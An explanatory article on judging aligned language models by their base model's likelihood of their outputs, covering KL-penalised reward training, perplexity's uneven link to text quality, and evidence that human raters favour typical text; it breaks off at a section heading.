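# Judging aligned language models by the likelihood their base model gives to their outputs

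## What does it mean to score an aligned model's outputs by their likelihood under the base model?

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Developers build today's chat assistants in two stages, pretraining and alignment. During pretraining, they train a model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The result is the base model, which researchers also call the prior. During alignment, they train the base model further on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or other rewards, to produce the aligned model that people talk to.

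Anyone who has the base model's weights can compute how probable an aligned model's answer is under the base model. The logarithm of that probability is the answer's prior likelihood. It takes little compute and no human raters, and researchers have taken it as a sign of fluency, naturalness and even variety. Some of these interpretations contradict each other, and resolving the contradictions takes a little mathematics.

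### From token probabilities to a score

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole string is the product of these conditional probabilities (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025, *Information Capacity*). *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings. Pretraining adjusts the model to give real text as much probability as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(next token) over the training text. Yuan and colleagues note that this loss also measures the length of the file when the text is compressed using the model's predictions, so better prediction means a smaller file.

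To score an output, suppose a user asks how to treat a wine stain and the aligned model answers "Blot it gently", which for simplicity is three tokens. Given the question, the base model assigns 0.5 to the first token, 0.2 to the second and 0.1 to the third. The product is 0.01. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log 0.5 + log 0.2 + log 0.1 = −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605

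So the log-likelihood of the answer is −4.61. Dividing by the three tokens and flipping the sign gives an average surprise of 1.54 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 2.21 bits in base 2. The exponential of the average surprise is the perplexity, here 4.6, which means the base model's uncertainty per token matched a choice among 4.6 equally likely options.

Dividing the log-likelihood by length makes a large difference. A 300-token answer with the same surprise per token has a log-likelihood of about −461, so ranking answers by the raw total would mostly sort them by length. The calculation should also include the prompt, because "Canberra" is an unlikely way to begin a random web page but a very likely reply to a question about Australia's capital. The perplexity formula in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) conditions every token on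 the problem and the earlier tokens of the response.

### Ratings, rewards and the penalty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant, using a recipe that many later projects adopted. Contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt; ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are preference ratings, and OpenAI used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

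What connects the number to the ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(rater prefers the first) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, raters should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88% of the time. Adding five to every reward doesn't change these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The reward is a stand-in for human judgement, which is itself noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

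In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that score well. Left alone, this goes wrong in a predictable way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the way to maximise average reward is to produce the single highest-scoring string every time. This would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

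objective = average reward − β × KL(aligned model ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence is penalized.

The reference model is easy to misidentify because it varies between setups. Korbak and colleagues use the pretrained model. In InstructGPT, and in the standard setup that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, it is the model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The penalty then measures how far the model has moved from that fine-tuned model, not from the raw base model. Some recent recipes for training models to reason, including DAPO and Oat-Zero, drop the penalty altogether.

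### The ideal aligned model

For the penalised objective there is an exact answer to what perfect training would produce. Write p(y) for the probability of output y under the reference model, here taken to be the base model, r(y) for its reward and q(y) for its probability under the ideal aligned model. Then

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version. One rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and q. That divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical, so q is the unique best solution.

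Take a prompt with only three possible answers and set β to 1:

| Answer | Prior p | Reward r | p × exp(r) | Aligned q | log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column sums to 2.154, which is Z, and dividing by it gives the aligned probabilities. C has the highest reward but comes second because its prior probability is so low. No simpler model does better than the ideal one. A model that keeps the prior unchanged has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A model that always answers C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a net score of −0.30. The ideal model has an average reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, for a net score of 0.77. The result also depends on β. At 0.5, the probability of C rises to 0.66. At 10, the three probabilities are 0.57, 0.31 and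 0.12, which are close to the prior.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence from the reward, and the ideal aligned model is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty then corresponds to a modest update. The prior remains a factor after alignment, so an answer with half the prior probability of another needs 0.69β more reward to be equally probable under the ideal aligned model. Tan and colleagues use the same formula to derive a trade-off between average reward and average prior likelihood in large samples of aligned text.

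All this describes the target of training, which real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that using an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early. For a model trained without a penalty, the formula is at best an analogy.

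### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The subject here is the base model's likelihood of the aligned model's outputs: the aligned model writes and the base model scores.

There is a good deal of evidence about the reverse measure, the likelihood that an aligned model gives to human text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base models of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions aligned by reinforcement learning, using nine collections of text. The aligned versions predicted the text worse in every collection, even the kind of chat data that alignment targets, and further fine-tuning on each collection did not close the gap. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that alignment raised perplexity by more than 4 for Llama-7B-Chat and nearly 3 for OLMo-7B-DPO. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found the same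 pattern in transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models gave the participants' responses a higher likelihood than their aligned versions did in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, but among instruction-tuned Qwen models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in generation 3.5.

An aligned model can be bad at predicting what people write and still produce text that its base model predicts easily, so these results don't show how the base model scores aligned text. Li and colleagues trained simple predictors on the internal states of a base and an aligned Llama 2 model. The base model's states predicted the aligned model's text better than the aligned model's states predicted the base model's text. The researchers conclude that aligned text still fits the base model, but that the aligned model has become worse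 at modeling the base model's text.

The log ratio of the two models on one text, log q(y) − log p(y), instead measures how much alignment raised or lowered the probability of that text. The values in the last column of the table rise in steps of exactly 1, as the rewards do. Multiplied by β, the log ratio equals the reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues built their training method on this fact. Any pair of aligned and reference models therefore defines an implicit reward. Prior likelihood is only one of the ratio's two terms, so it can rank answers differently. Answer C, for example, has the highest log ratio in the table and the lowest prior probability.

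Averaged over the aligned model's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence, and it splits into two parts:

KL(aligned ‖ base) = base model's average surprise at aligned outputs − entropy of the aligned model

Entropy is a model's average surprise at its own outputs, and it is high when the outputs vary a lot. The equation shows that low surprise under the base model does not imply that the aligned model has stayed close to it. If alignment left a model that always gives answer A, the base model's surprise would be 0.51 nats per answer, well below the 0.90 it averages on its own outputs, even though the aligned model would never give any of the base model's other answers.

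The term "perplexity" does not specify which model is scoring whose text. In the current debate about pacing AI development, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for comparing developers and informing safety standards. There it measures how well a model predicts text and does not involve scoring an aligned model's outputs.

### Why trust the score, and why not

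People use likelihood under the base model as a sign of quality because pretraining teaches that model what human text looks like. Tan and colleagues describe the common belief that, if the base model's probabilities are well calibrated, likelier strings should be more human-like and readers should judge them better. On this view, a very unlikely output is suspect because its grammar may have broken down, or the aligned model may have drifted into gibberish that the reward model scores highly. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends perplexity for a similar purpose, detecting garbled text when there is no correct version to compare it with, but only as a weak proxy that cannot confirm that the meaning is right.

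Alignment researchers have often used the score as a safety check after training. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) calls this common practice. It used GPT-3 to score the outputs of a newly aligned 7-billion-parameter model, found no significant change in perplexity, and concluded that alignment had preserved the quality of the text. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) ranks chat models by the perplexity of their scientific abstracts under GPT-2. Llama-3-8B was the most fluent on the simplification task, with a perplexity of 16.06. Both papers scored outputs with an outside model, not the tested model's own base model. Such a score can still flag odd text, but the outside model is not the p in the formula, so the formula doesn't predict how alignment should change the score.

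Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious claim in *Verbalized Sampling*. They use base-model likelihood as a proxy for how typical a text is, without equating typical with good. They hypothesise that human raters have a typicality bias, favouring typical text even when it is no more useful.

The objection to the whole practice is that alignment is meant to change the base model's distribution, so an output can be unlikely under the base model because alignment worked. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, training data contain many common coding mistakes, and good solutions may be rare.

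The three-answer example shows that we can learn little from a change in the score alone. Alignment raises the base model's average surprise from 0.90 to 1.39 nats per answer. If the rewards are reversed, so that A earns 2 and C earns 0, and nothing else changes, the ideal model gives A a probability of 0.83 and the average surprise falls to 0.65 nats. Training succeeds completely in both cases. Whether the score rises or falls depends on whether the raters like what the base model already favoured.

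Published results fit this. In *RLCD* (2023), an alignment method tested on LLaMA-7B produced story outlines with a perplexity of 2.26 under GPT-3, against 2.17 for the unaligned model. The paper suggests that this may be because the method's outlines were more interesting. A rival method that did poorly in the main alignment tests had the lowest perplexity, 2.02. These gaps are too small to support a ranking in either direction. The gap is larger in *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of rewriting machine text in a human style. Human reference text had a perplexity of 23.69 under GPT-2, while Mistral-7B's rewrites were far more predictable, at 9.03. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most serious problems with treating low perplexity as a sign of fluency: perplexity can be low for text that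 merely repeats itself and high for fluent text in a complex style.

The two sides are partly talking about different outputs. The argument for the score is strongest for text so improbable that something has probably gone wrong. The objection applies when the answers are all readable and differ moderately in likelihood, as in most comparisons of aligned models.

Researchers who train models to reason also use base-model likelihood to study what training changed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* sampled 16 responses to each of two competition mathematics problems from a base model and from its reinforcement-trained version. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The paper took this as evidence that training had mostly made existing lines of reasoning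 more frequent. *SAGE* (2026) starts from the same observation and treats high perplexity as desirable, a sign that a model still reaches solutions its base rarely produces. That analysis also rests on two problems, and it counts all sampled responses, so the high-perplexity ones may include failed attempts as well as rare solutions.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared solution routes and found that 487 of 3,840 responses (12.7%) from a reinforcement-trained model followed a route absent from the base model's responses to the same question. With only 16 base responses per question, absence is weak evidence that a route is new. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such sets of 16 responses.

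## Why was likelihood expected to track quality before models were aligned?

Before alignment became routine, researchers often used the same language model to write text and to score it. They believed that likelier text was more human-like and therefore better, which shaped both how they generated text and how they judged it. Machine translation relied on this idea. Its standard method, beam search, builds a translation from left to right, keeping only the few most probable partial translations at each step to try to approximate the most probable full translation.

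Some of the best early evidence that likelihood tracks quality came from chatbots. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues compared versions of Google's chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and each version's score was the average of the two percentages. Versions with lower perplexity on human conversations scored higher, and a linear fit explained 93% of the variation in scores. The best version trained purely on prediction scored 72%, compared with 86% for people.

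However, that perplexity is measured on human text, so it can rank models without showing that a given model's more probable replies are better. The same study gives a reason to doubt that they are. A dummy bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense in 70% of its replies, compared with 62% for the real chatbot DialoGPT, but none of the dummy bot's replies was specific.

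### Cutting off unlikely words

Generating text requires a rule for choosing each next token. Pure sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Tens of thousands of tokens are individually improbable, but their probabilities add up. If unsuitable tokens hold 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage will contain four of them on average, and each one distorts the context for everything after it.

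*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, with k set to 10. The stories were better than those from beam search, which tended to produce repetition and stock phrases. But a fixed k doesn't suit every position, because the number of sensible continuations can range from one to hundreds. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the rule keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

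The success of these rules seemed to confirm that probable text is good text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a non-zero probability in real language. On this account, the cut-off works because it removes the model's mistakes, which is no reason to expect text to keep improving as it becomes more probable.

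### What the most probable text looks like

In translation, the mismatch between likelihood and quality stayed partly hidden because beam search usually fails to find the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote an exact search, which does find it. Adding a token cannot raise a string's probability, so the search could abandon a partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English-German test. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was the empty string. BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation, was 30.3 for beam search and 2.1 for exact search.

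Much of this failure is due to length. For almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. On a little under half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne tried dividing the log-probability by length. Exact search then scored 36.4, up from 27.2 without the correction and close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They regard the correction as a patch on a faulty model. Even so, in translation, using the average surprise per token avoids most of the loss in quality from using the raw total.

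It offers no such protection in open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an unaligned OpenAI model, generate 5,000 passages by continuing web documents for up to 200 tokens, and then scored the text with the same model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
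| Always the likeliest token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Human text had an average surprise of about 2.5 nats per token, while beam-search text had about 0.4. One beam-search continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable, for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. Once a loop starts, each further token adds very little surprise, so the average falls and the text scores better as the loop gets longer.

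The last row shows an error in the opposite direction. If GPT-2 modeled web text perfectly, its random samples would be as likely under the model, on average, as human passages. They were considerably less likely, because unlikely tokens had led the model into contexts from which it could not recover.

### Why the likeliest string is unusual

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text avoids maximum probability because people try not to state the obvious. That may be true, but human text would fall short of the maximum even if people made no such effort. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

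If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it will practically never happen. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 8%. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

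In terms of surprise, all heads averages 0.51 nats per toss. The coin's entropy, its average surprise over all outcomes, is 0.67 nats, and sequences with 50 to 70 heads all lie between 0.63 and 0.71. Information theorists call sequences near the entropy typical. In this sense the most probable sequence is not typical. (In *Verbalized Sampling*, by contrast, "typical" text means text with a high likelihood.)

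The analogy with language is loose, since the standard theorem about typical sequences requires a more regular process than a language model. The analogy also explains only why the most probable text is rare, not why it is bad. The most probable texts have faults such as looping endlessly or being empty, and a run of 100 heads has no comparable fault.

### Ratings across the whole range

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowd workers to rate the quality of 100 GPT-2 continuations, each 30 tokens long, that ranged from very unlikely to very likely. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' season, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that drifted into copying the prompt had −14. A continuation full of garbled names had −229.

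The turning point comes to 1.94 nats per token, a perplexity of 6.9, which is more predictable than the human text in Holtzman and colleagues' table. The two studies used passages of different lengths, and each point on the rating curve averages only five sentences, so the peak's exact location is uncertain, though the curve's overall shape is more certain. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's random samples lay beyond the turning point, as the coin example would suggest, so the problem appears mainly when a method is designed to favour probable text.

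Two further experiments in the same study count against using likelihood as a general measure of quality. When Zhang and colleagues paired continuations with the same total likelihood, raters still preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to pure samples. That temperature favours likely tokens at each step. The researchers also built a sampler that favoured probable whole strings but rejected any beyond the turning point. It did worse than every other method they tested. One reason they give is that a single cut-off doesn't suit every prompt. Theirs removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half the samples for others.

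To predict where the peak should be, Meister and colleagues proposed the expected information hypothesis, which holds that human-like text carries an amount of information, meaning total surprise, close to the entropy of natural language. On this view, text with too little information is dull and text with too much is hard to follow. They tested this on stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from another model, BART, and had five people rate each of more than 3,000 texts. For every prompt or article, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 random samples. Texts whose information was within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than the others, and the worst-rated stories tended to have far too little information.

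This is good evidence that readers dislike overly predictable text, but much weaker evidence that they dislike overly surprising text. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that fewer than 5% of the rated texts were more surprising than the chosen range, because most of their generation methods favoured probable text. The human reference texts also clustered around the entropy, but this is weaker evidence than the ratings of machine text, because a model that fits human writing well will assign it about as much probability as its own samples, whatever readers think of it.

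### Two results from 2026

The early failures involved obviously broken text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proved that perplexity can also miss an error in a sequence that looks correct. The proof concerns copying strings of zeros and ones, and it covers most Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

A model that copies one string correctly and confidently at any length will fail to copy a long enough version with one bit flipped. The flipped bit is such a small part of the input that the model's predictions hardly change, so it outputs the original string. Yet it gives the altered string, the correct answer, a very low perplexity, because the one bad prediction is averaged over the whole string. If the model gives a probability of 0.999 to each of 999 bits and 0.0001 to the flipped one, the average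 surprise is 0.01 nats and the perplexity is 1.01. If the model is certain of the original string, the average surprise of the altered one approaches zero as the strings get longer.

In experiments with a small Transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the perplexities of the two strings converged while the chance of copying the altered one correctly fell sharply, although Gemma's results were noisy. The guarantee applies only to sufficiently long strings, but averaging over tokens has a similar effect more generally. A long answer that goes wrong at one decisive token can have nearly the same perplexity as a correct answer.

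Veličković and colleagues also examined using perplexity to choose between models. They trained a Transformer to tell whether a bit string contains an odd number of ones and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity tended to perform better, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and performance. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply, so a model that is right more often can still have a higher perplexity. The Meena result may therefore depend on having tested every version on the kind of conversation it was trained on.

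In the second 2026 result, Macocco and colleagues pushed both base and instruction-tuned models to write about assigned concepts, such as carrots, using prompts, fine-tuning or direct changes to the models' internal states. They used a separate language model to rate fluency, and its ratings agreed substantially with those of human raters. They computed perplexity with an outside base model, OLMo2-13B. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was zero.

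Their examples show how that can happen. Among five sample texts, the one with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, just repeated that carrots are carrots. Next, at 5.15, were two very plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A. A well-formed sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun had a perplexity of 17.47, and the short question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31. A rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall, so an inverted U could also produce a value near zero. The share of distinct words in a text did much better, with a correlation of 0.81, though largely because repetition was the main problem.

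### From unaligned to aligned text

If the inverted U also holds for aligned models, the correlation between likelihood and ratings will depend on which outputs a study includes. Ratings should rise with likelihood across outputs that range from gibberish to ordinary prose, but fall as likelihood increases further, from ordinary prose to bland or repetitive text. Two studies could therefore correctly report correlations of opposite sign, and a study whose outputs span the peak could find no correlation.

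These experiments can't show whether the curve holds for aligned models or where it would peak. The curve came from ratings of text from unaligned models, and the raters judged fluency, naturalness or general quality, not whether an answer solved someone's problem. The same model also wrote and scored the text. Its most predictable outputs came from methods that favoured probable text, and they often repeated the same words in a loop. An aligned model could produce equally predictable text because training taught it to give a clear, standard answer, and readers might be happy with that.

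The type of task probably matters too. A question about Australia's capital has one good answer, so the most probable reply may well be the best, but when the request is for a story, the most probable reply is more likely to be dull. Tan and colleagues note that aligned models resemble translation systems mathematically, and that earlier work on translation found relations between probability and quality that don't appear in unconditional models. They conclude that nobody could have predicted how alignment would change the relation.

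## Do human raters prefer text that the base model finds likely?

Preference ratings provide a more direct test for aligned models, because a base model can compute the likelihood of the same responses that people rated. If more likely responses tend to get better ratings, they may be better responses, or raters may like familiar text regardless of its quality.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., October 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues for the second reason, typicality bias, using findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Text that is easy to process seems more truthful and of higher quality, and people are less critical of information that fits their expectations.

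To make the hypothesis testable, Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y as

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y) + ε

Here u(y) is the response's true usefulness, log p(y) is its prior log-likelihood, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The weight α measures the bias. If α is zero, raters reward usefulness alone. If α is positive, the likelier of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

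### The HelpSteer regressions

Estimating α requires a rating of usefulness that is separate from the overall rating. For the *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues used correctness as the measure of true usefulness and overall helpfulness as the reward.

They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then computed each response's average log-likelihood per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the difference in likelihood predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating. They also ran a second regression on 28,283 pairs, including pairs with different correctness ratings, and controlled for that difference.

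| Base model | Pairs | Weight α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Implied standard deviation (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 | 0.6 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 1.80 | 1.3 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 1.83 | 1.2 |

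The last column follows from the two before it, since the odds ratio is the exponential of the weight times the standard deviation.

A weight of 0.57 means that if one response is likelier by 1 nat per token, the odds that raters find it more helpful are e^0.57, or 1.77 to 1, which is a 64% chance. But 1 nat per token is a large gap, nearly a threefold difference in perplexity. At a more typical gap of one standard deviation, the chance is 59% under Llama and 60% under GLM. The standard errors are about 0.07, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁴).

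In the larger regression the weights are lower, but the odds ratios are higher because likelihood varies about twice as much in the full set of pairs. Each nat has slightly less weight, but the typical gap in likelihood is larger. The extra variation may come from poor responses that are both less correct and less fluent.

The regression predicts which of two responses raters found more helpful. It leaves out pairs they rated equally helpful, so the 59% applies only to pairs in which raters saw a difference. Ties are probably common when two responses are equally correct, because helpfulness and correctness ratings are closely related. The regression also fits a single slope. If ratings rise with likelihood and then fall, as they did for GPT-2's text, a positive slope shows only that the rise outweighs the fall in this dataset.

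### Equal correctness is not equal quality

Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters favour typical text "independent of correctness". The regressions support that, but they don't show that the preference is a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in other ways that matter to a reader, such as clarity, organisation and how closely they match what the user asked.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes HelpSteer's successor, reports that helpfulness in HelpSteer has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Pairs with equal correctness can still differ in coherence. A base model will usually give a muddled answer a lower likelihood, and raters will rightly find it less helpful. Some of the 0.57 could come from these differences in coherence. HelpSteer contains coherence and verbosity ratings, so adding them to the regression would be an easy check.

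The answers in each pair are only roughly equal in correctness, because annotators rated it on a five-point scale and two answers with the same score may contain different numbers of small errors. If the more accurate answer also tends to be more likely under the base model, the regression will count a preference for accuracy as a preference for typicality.

The true α could also be larger than the estimate. If easy text seems more truthful, as the psychological research suggests, raters may give typical answers correctness ratings that are too high. Comparing only answers with equal correctness ratings would then exclude part of the bias that α measures.

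Predictability may also benefit readers. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026), a study of administrative documents, builds on surprisal theory, which links the predictability of words to how easily people process them. A rater who prefers the predictable answer may have found it easier to read. But Černý and colleagues point out that some text is highly predictable for a language model and still incomprehensible to people.

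Length is another possible explanation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that annotators in several preference-collection projects tended to choose the longer response. Average surprise per token often falls as a text goes on, because later tokens have more context. A preference for long answers could therefore look like a preference for likely ones.

Controlling for length is hard because longer answers often contain more useful material. In the human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better output was longer in 99.3% of cases, and annotators chose the better output 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed the lengths and had 12 annotators judge 300 pairs again, but concluded that they still could not distinguish a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

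Formatting could raise or lower the estimate. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found biases in human, GPT-4 and open-source preference judgements involving features such as lists, bold text, emoji and links. A numbered list is fairly predictable once it has begun, but an emoji in the middle of a sentence usually isn't. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), users disagreed most about links, emoji and tables when judged accuracy was the same, and 46% disliked emoji. An average weight can therefore hide groups of raters with opposite tastes.

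These alternatives could explain part of the coefficient, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. A regression on human ratings that included coherence, length and format together would be the decisive test, but none seems to have appeared in 2026. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), for instance, cites typicality bias as background and studies the preferences of automatic judges.

### Evidence from other preference data

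Zhang and colleagues looked at four more datasets: OpenAI's TL;DR summaries, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Skywork Preference. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and scored them with five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In every case, the preferred response was the likelier one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 2 points, so even the smallest effect is probably real.

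These figures are weaker evidence of bias than the regressions because they don't control for quality. If base models give good answers a higher likelihood, raters will prefer the likelier response more than half the time even if they have no preference for typical text. Larger models showed higher rates, which could be because their likelihoods better reflect what people find familiar or because they better reflect quality.

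Zhang and colleagues explain that most of these datasets have no separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 does, so they could have repeated the regression there. That would have been a demanding test, because correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer2, compared with about 73% in HelpSteer, which leaves much less for typicality or anything else to explain. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness also fell, from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2.

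Of these datasets, only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 have labels that clearly come from people. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and automatic judges may have their own bias toward predictable text. Skywork's labels come from a mixture of sources. TL;DR is the most independent check, because HelpSteer2 is a successor to the dataset in the main regressions, but TL;DR covers only summaries.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found a weaker relation in an earlier study, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. They studied how well alignment teaches models to rank responses, but they also tested models before alignment. The table shows the range across seven of these unaligned models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Guessing would score 50%.

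| Preference data | Average per token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set (crowd workers compare chatbot replies) | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation set (several human raters per pair, ties removed) | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set (Reddit votes) | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set (Reddit votes) | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |

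On the first two datasets, the per-token results are barely above chance. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples from each, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so most of these results are compatible with no relation between likelihood and human preference. The agreement among several models adds little evidence, because they all scored the same examples.

The Reddit results are stranger, because per-token accuracy is well above chance on the training set and well below it on the test set. The gap is more than 10 points, too large to be sampling error. Whatever differs between the two sets has a larger effect than the typicality bias in most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The labels are also unusual, since a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than another but got more votes.

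When the likelihood of a response is not divided by its length, the relation reverses in all four rows, and the preferred response is usually the less likely one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to length, since preferred responses are usually longer.

Only one of their datasets, a synthetic collection of paired model outputs, showed a strong positive relation. On it, the same seven models reached 82% to 94% per token and 66% to 78% on whole responses. Synthetic data is weak evidence about human taste, but this result shows how much the relation can depend on which responses are in the pairs.

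The models in this study are old and small by current standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found higher rates with larger models, so size may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

The base model's ranking matters partly because alignment may not change it much. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF using direct preference optimization, the method Rafailov and colleagues built on the log ratio. By the time the model performed best on held-out data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked incorrectly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

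### How a taste for likely text would sharpen a model

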